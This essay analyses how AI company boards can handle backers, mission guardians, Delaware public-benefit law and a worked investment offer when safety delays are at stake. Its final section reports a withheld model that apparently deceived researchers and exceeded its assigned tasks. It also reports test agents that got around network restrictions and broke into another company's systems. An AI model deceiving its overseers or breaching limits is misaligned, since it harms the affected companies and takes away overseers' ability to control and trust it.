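A board has less reason to fear a backer if the company does not depend on that backer. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued that a stock market listing would make Anthropic less reliant on Google and Amazon. Investors have their own reasons to want less reliance. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) warned that it would lower one of the company's scores unless the prospectus contained a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. Contracts that end in different years also reduce dependence, because the board never has to renegotiate most of the company's computing capacity at once.

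But several suppliers that each require minimum payments leave a company as dependent on revenue as one large supplier does. Public shareholders can add pressure too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected that some of them might value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Diversifying therefore protects a board against one backer's threat, but not against the need to grow. To reduce that need, the board has to limit the company's total fixed commitments, which may leave the company with less computing power than its competitors.

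### Letting backers act as a check

Fried and Reiter see two dangers with mission guardians. The guardians may give in to investors, which is the usual criticism, but they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and no pay scheme can reward them for serving humanity.

Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt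 the investors and also brought about the opposite of what the directors themselves wanted.

They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. For this reason, they approve of the shareholders' failsafe in Anthropic's original trust. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News soon after the crisis similarly regretted that nobody on OpenAI's board represented economic interests.

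The Ben & Jerry's dispute is weak evidence for trusting backers' judgement. Unilever had more power than the directors, but that does not make it right about the licence. The dispute was also about politics rather than a dangerous product. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, because they focus mainly on the risk to investors.

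Backers have not done much to restrain founders either. Microsoft supported Altman in 2023, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that give them no say over its founders. Still, a board should take one part of Fried and Reiter's argument seriously and ask, before it acts, whether failure would leave the mission worse off than doing nothing.

### Leaving the decision to outside law

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that AI companies cannot govern themselves. In the *Economist* in May 2024, they argued that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when so much profit is at stake (TIME, 2024). They also stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, according to Business Insider. In a talk that spring, Toner said companies should have to tell the public what their systems can do and how they manage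 the risks. She also wanted outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", OODA Loop reports.

IAI's *We need to democratize AI* draws a different lesson from the same crisis. It calls state regulation sluggish and proposes making companies' own governance more representative of the people AI affects. Under Toner's proposals, too, the company would still decide whether to release a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

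Outside law is the best answer to the problem of competitors because it can bind all of them. It also helps a board negotiate, since the board can't waive a legal duty to delay as a concession to a backer. But directors can't wait for legislators to act before they answer offers and objections, and existing law already gives them a lot of freedom in how they respond.

### What the law lets directors weigh, and who can sue

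Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance profit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets no weights. Fried and Reiter note that directors could weight profit at 20% and the other two at 40% each, and that Delaware's courts have offered no guidance.

A balancing decision is legally safe if the directors are informed and disinterested, and the decision isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any reasoned decision to accept or refuse a backer's offer would pass. The requirement that directors be disinterested matters most in practice. A director who works for the backer, or owns a large stake in it, could make the board lose this protection and should stay out of the vote.

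Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue over the balance. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares, alone or together. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2% is worth about $17 billion, so Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon could each sue alone, but an employee with a few million dollars of stock could not. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, this is about 24,100 shares. The Delaware Code's threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google appear to qualify too.

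A shareholder who won a lawsuit against OpenAI's directors would rarely get money from them, because the charter protects directors who have no conflict of interest. The lawsuit could still delay a decision or make one public.

| Board and decision | What directors must consider | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all decisions | Profit, people affected and the mission | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
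| OpenAI Group, ordinary business | Profit, people affected and the mission | Shareholders with 2% |
| OpenAI Group, safety and security | Only the mission | Mainly the attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation, all decisions | Only the mission | The attorneys general |

The lawyers in LegalTech News explain that nonprofit directors in Delaware must meet standards of care and loyalty that courts developed for ordinary companies. They doubt that OpenAI's old board could put humanity's interests ahead of all others to the exclusion of investors and employees. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors apparently had a duty only to the mission. Their reading fits better with OpenAI's advice to its early investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

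OpenAI's 2025 charter forbids the directors to consider shareholders' returns when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general define such questions to include everything the Foundation's safety committee does or decides, so the committee can help determine what counts as safety. If it formally objects to a clause in a cloud contract, the Group's directors should not weigh that objection against profit.

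OpenAI's charter also gives outside shareholders a way to punish a director. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the late-2026 ownership estimates, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia together have about 59% of those votes, so they would need help from employees or other investors. Fried and Reiter think this power is weak because the Foundation chooses the replacement. The Foundation would indeed keep control of the board, but a director who leads the opposition to a deal might still worry about losing the seat.

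### A $10 billion offer, worked through

Suppose an AI company has $6 billion in cash and loses $500 million a month, so it can last a year without new money. A cloud company offers to invest $10 billion, half at signing and half when the AI company releases its next model, if that happens within nine months. In return, the AI company must use and sell through only this cloud for five years and license all its technology, including future models, to the cloud company. Other investors offer $6 billion upfront and ask for no exclusivity or licence. The figures are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted terms of each kind.

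The board should first work out what happens if it delays the model. Suppose the company plans to release it after six months, but a safety problem would postpone the release by another six. The company would lose $300 million of revenue per month of delay, or $1.8 billion in total.

| | $10 billion offer | $6 billion offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after a year if the model is on time | $10 billion | $6 billion |
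| Cash after a year if the board delays it | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

Under the larger offer, the board could still delay the model, but doing so would cost nearly four times as much. On expected cash alone, the larger offer is still better unless the board thinks a delay is more than 80% likely. However, the company would lose the second payment when it most needs money and when a delay matters most to its mission.

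The board could ask the backer to extend the deadline by the length of any delay that the safety committee orders. The cost of a six-month delay would then return to $1.8 billion, because the second payment would arrive late instead of not at all. If the board thinks such a delay is 20% likely, this clause is worth about $1 billion to it on average, and it could accept a somewhat lower share price in return. The backer would reasonably worry that the company might call every missed deadline a safety delay. Limiting the extension to nine months and having an outside evaluator confirm the reason for the delay would make that harder.

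The board's alternatives depend on timing. The company can negotiate for months now, but after nine months without a deal it would have only $1.5 billion left. The board should start early and get the other investors to commit in writing to keeping their $6 billion offer open. By the outside option rule, that offer will improve the backer's terms only if it is better for the company than the deal the backer would otherwise propose. It is mainly useful for deciding when to walk away. The board should also find out whether the backer could easily sell the same capacity to someone else.

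Irreversible terms deserve more attention than expensive ones. Exclusivity ends after five years, and the company can replace lost money by selling more shares. But it cannot take back a model the backer has copied, or what the backer's engineers have learned about how it works. A broad licence could even let the backer use a model that the board considers too dangerous to release.

The licence also makes it easier for the backer to **hire the staff**. A backer that owns the data centres and already has the kind of licence Microsoft had to buy from Inflection lacks only the people. By granting the licence, the board gives away a permission it could otherwise refuse or sell in a hiring deal.

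| Part of the offer | What could go wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Second payment | A safety delay forfeits $5 billion | A later deadline when the safety committee orders a delay |
| Exclusive cloud | The backer supplies too little capacity | The right to buy 30% elsewhere, and an end to exclusivity if the backer misses a delivery or payment |
| Licence to future models | The backer uses a model the board has withheld | A licence only to models the company has released |
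| Copies of the technology | The company cannot recover them | Access through the company's own service |
| Contact with the staff | The backer learns whom to hire | A lawful limit on recruiting, and no licence to new models if the backer hires a large part of the team |

If the backer will change only one term, the board should ask it to limit the licence. If the backer refuses, the $6 billion offer is probably better for a board that takes its mission seriously, although the company would have $4 billion less after a year in which everything went well. The company might then fall behind its competitors, and the board should acknowledge this risk before it votes.

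The outside directors need their own lawyer and financial adviser because managers who own shares gain when a large investment raises the company's value, and they may know the backer's executives well. Each director should see the delay calculation before the vote, because asking for a different deadline will be much harder once the company has spent the first $5 billion.

### Conduct during a dispute

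Suppose the board took the money and now wants to delay the model, and the backer objects. Before announcing anything, the directors should work out how many months the company's cash would last without the backer, and how much computing capacity the backer must keep supplying under contract. But they should not request a payment while hiding a decision that would entitle the backer to refuse it, because the backer could sue for misrepresentation.

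The staff need similar attention. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman about two weeks before the employees' share sale was due to close. Unless the danger is urgent, a board should wait until such a sale closes or arrange to replace the money. It should also have any retention pay ready, and at least one respected manager should know the board's reasons and agree to defend them.

**Whom to tell, and when,** depends on whose cooperation the board needs. A board needs little from the backer to withhold a model, so it can consult the backer before deciding and may learn something useful. If it plans to dismiss the chief executive, however, an early warning gives everyone time to organise against the decision. An article by lawyers in LegalTech News advises boards to consult widely and think several moves ahead. This is sound advice about lawyers and communications experts, but it underrates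 the danger of a leak. A reasonable compromise is to tell the successor and outside advisers beforehand, and the backer after the vote, shortly before the announcement. Microsoft heard about Sam Altman's dismissal from Mira Murati, but a director should make that call, explain who will run the company, and stay available afterwards.

The board's defeat doesn't mean it was wrong, though the same lawyers argue that Altman's quick return proves it should have given more weight to the money he brought in. The employees' revolt shows that the directors misjudged their own power, but it cannot establish what their duties were.

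**Written reasons** protect directors legally and make it harder for others to invent a motive. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it, then adding what happened afterward. The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome, and the public version should omit that person's name. Directors should also write down any objection a backer makes by telephone and ask the backer to confirm it. They should write only what they have checked, because a court may publish it, as happened with Sutskever's memo.

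A company can also prepare investors long before a dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought shares after that will struggle to claim surprise when the board delays a model. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Warnings probably help more in court than in a negotiation. OpenAI's investors campaigned for Altman's return even though the company had bluntly advised treating an investment as a donation.

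**When to concede** depends partly on what the board can recover later. It can usually give way on price or contract length, and should if that preserves its decision to withhold a model. It should also give way if the backer shows that the board's safety evidence is wrong. It may have to concede when holding out would move the researchers and their work to a company with less oversight, as OpenAI's directors feared in 2023. In that case, it should concede while it still has something the other side wants. OpenAI's directors bargained with their power to appoint successors, and obtained an investigation and kept one seat. The directors of Ben & Jerry's fought on for years, and after Unilever spun off the business in 2025, its new parent company imposed rules that forced out the remaining directors. They are challenging those rules in court.

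### Who made the costly decisions of 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers, and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

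The decision came at an awkward time, because OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion, but conditions were otherwise good for saying no. OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Amazon had finished paying its $50 billion in July, so it had no instalment left to withhold. OpenAI later lowered its fundraising target, but nobody has shown that the cancelled model was the cause.

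It is less clear who cancelled the release. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained the decision, which suggests that management made it or at least proposed it. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds, but no public account establishes whether the committee ordered this cancellation, approved it or simply heard about it. No backer is known to have objected. The case therefore shows that OpenAI can give up a release, but not whether the board could cancel one against the wishes of managers or Microsoft.

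A board also depends on staff to recognise problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Until then, the committee's power to stop a model was of little use because nobody had identified the danger.

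In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to pause development of a model that might be dangerous. Fried and Reiter cite the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, and they attribute the change to competition. A shortage of money is unlikely to have caused it, since Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier. Investors may still have wanted the change, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it.

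The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required directors to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the board should have been involved. Neither the directors' individual votes nor the trustees' advice is public. Kingston notes that directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority until 14 April, seven weeks after the change. The trust already had the right to fill a fourth seat by then, so its delay in doing so may have mattered as much as the limits on its power.

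One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause does much less good when a competitor already sells an equally capable model. But the old commitment was useful in bargaining, because a director could tell an impatient backer that the company had promised in advance to stop. Under the new rule, the backer can answer that a competitor has caught up and the promise no longer applies. Google could create this situation itself by releasing a model as capable as the one Anthropic wanted to pause.
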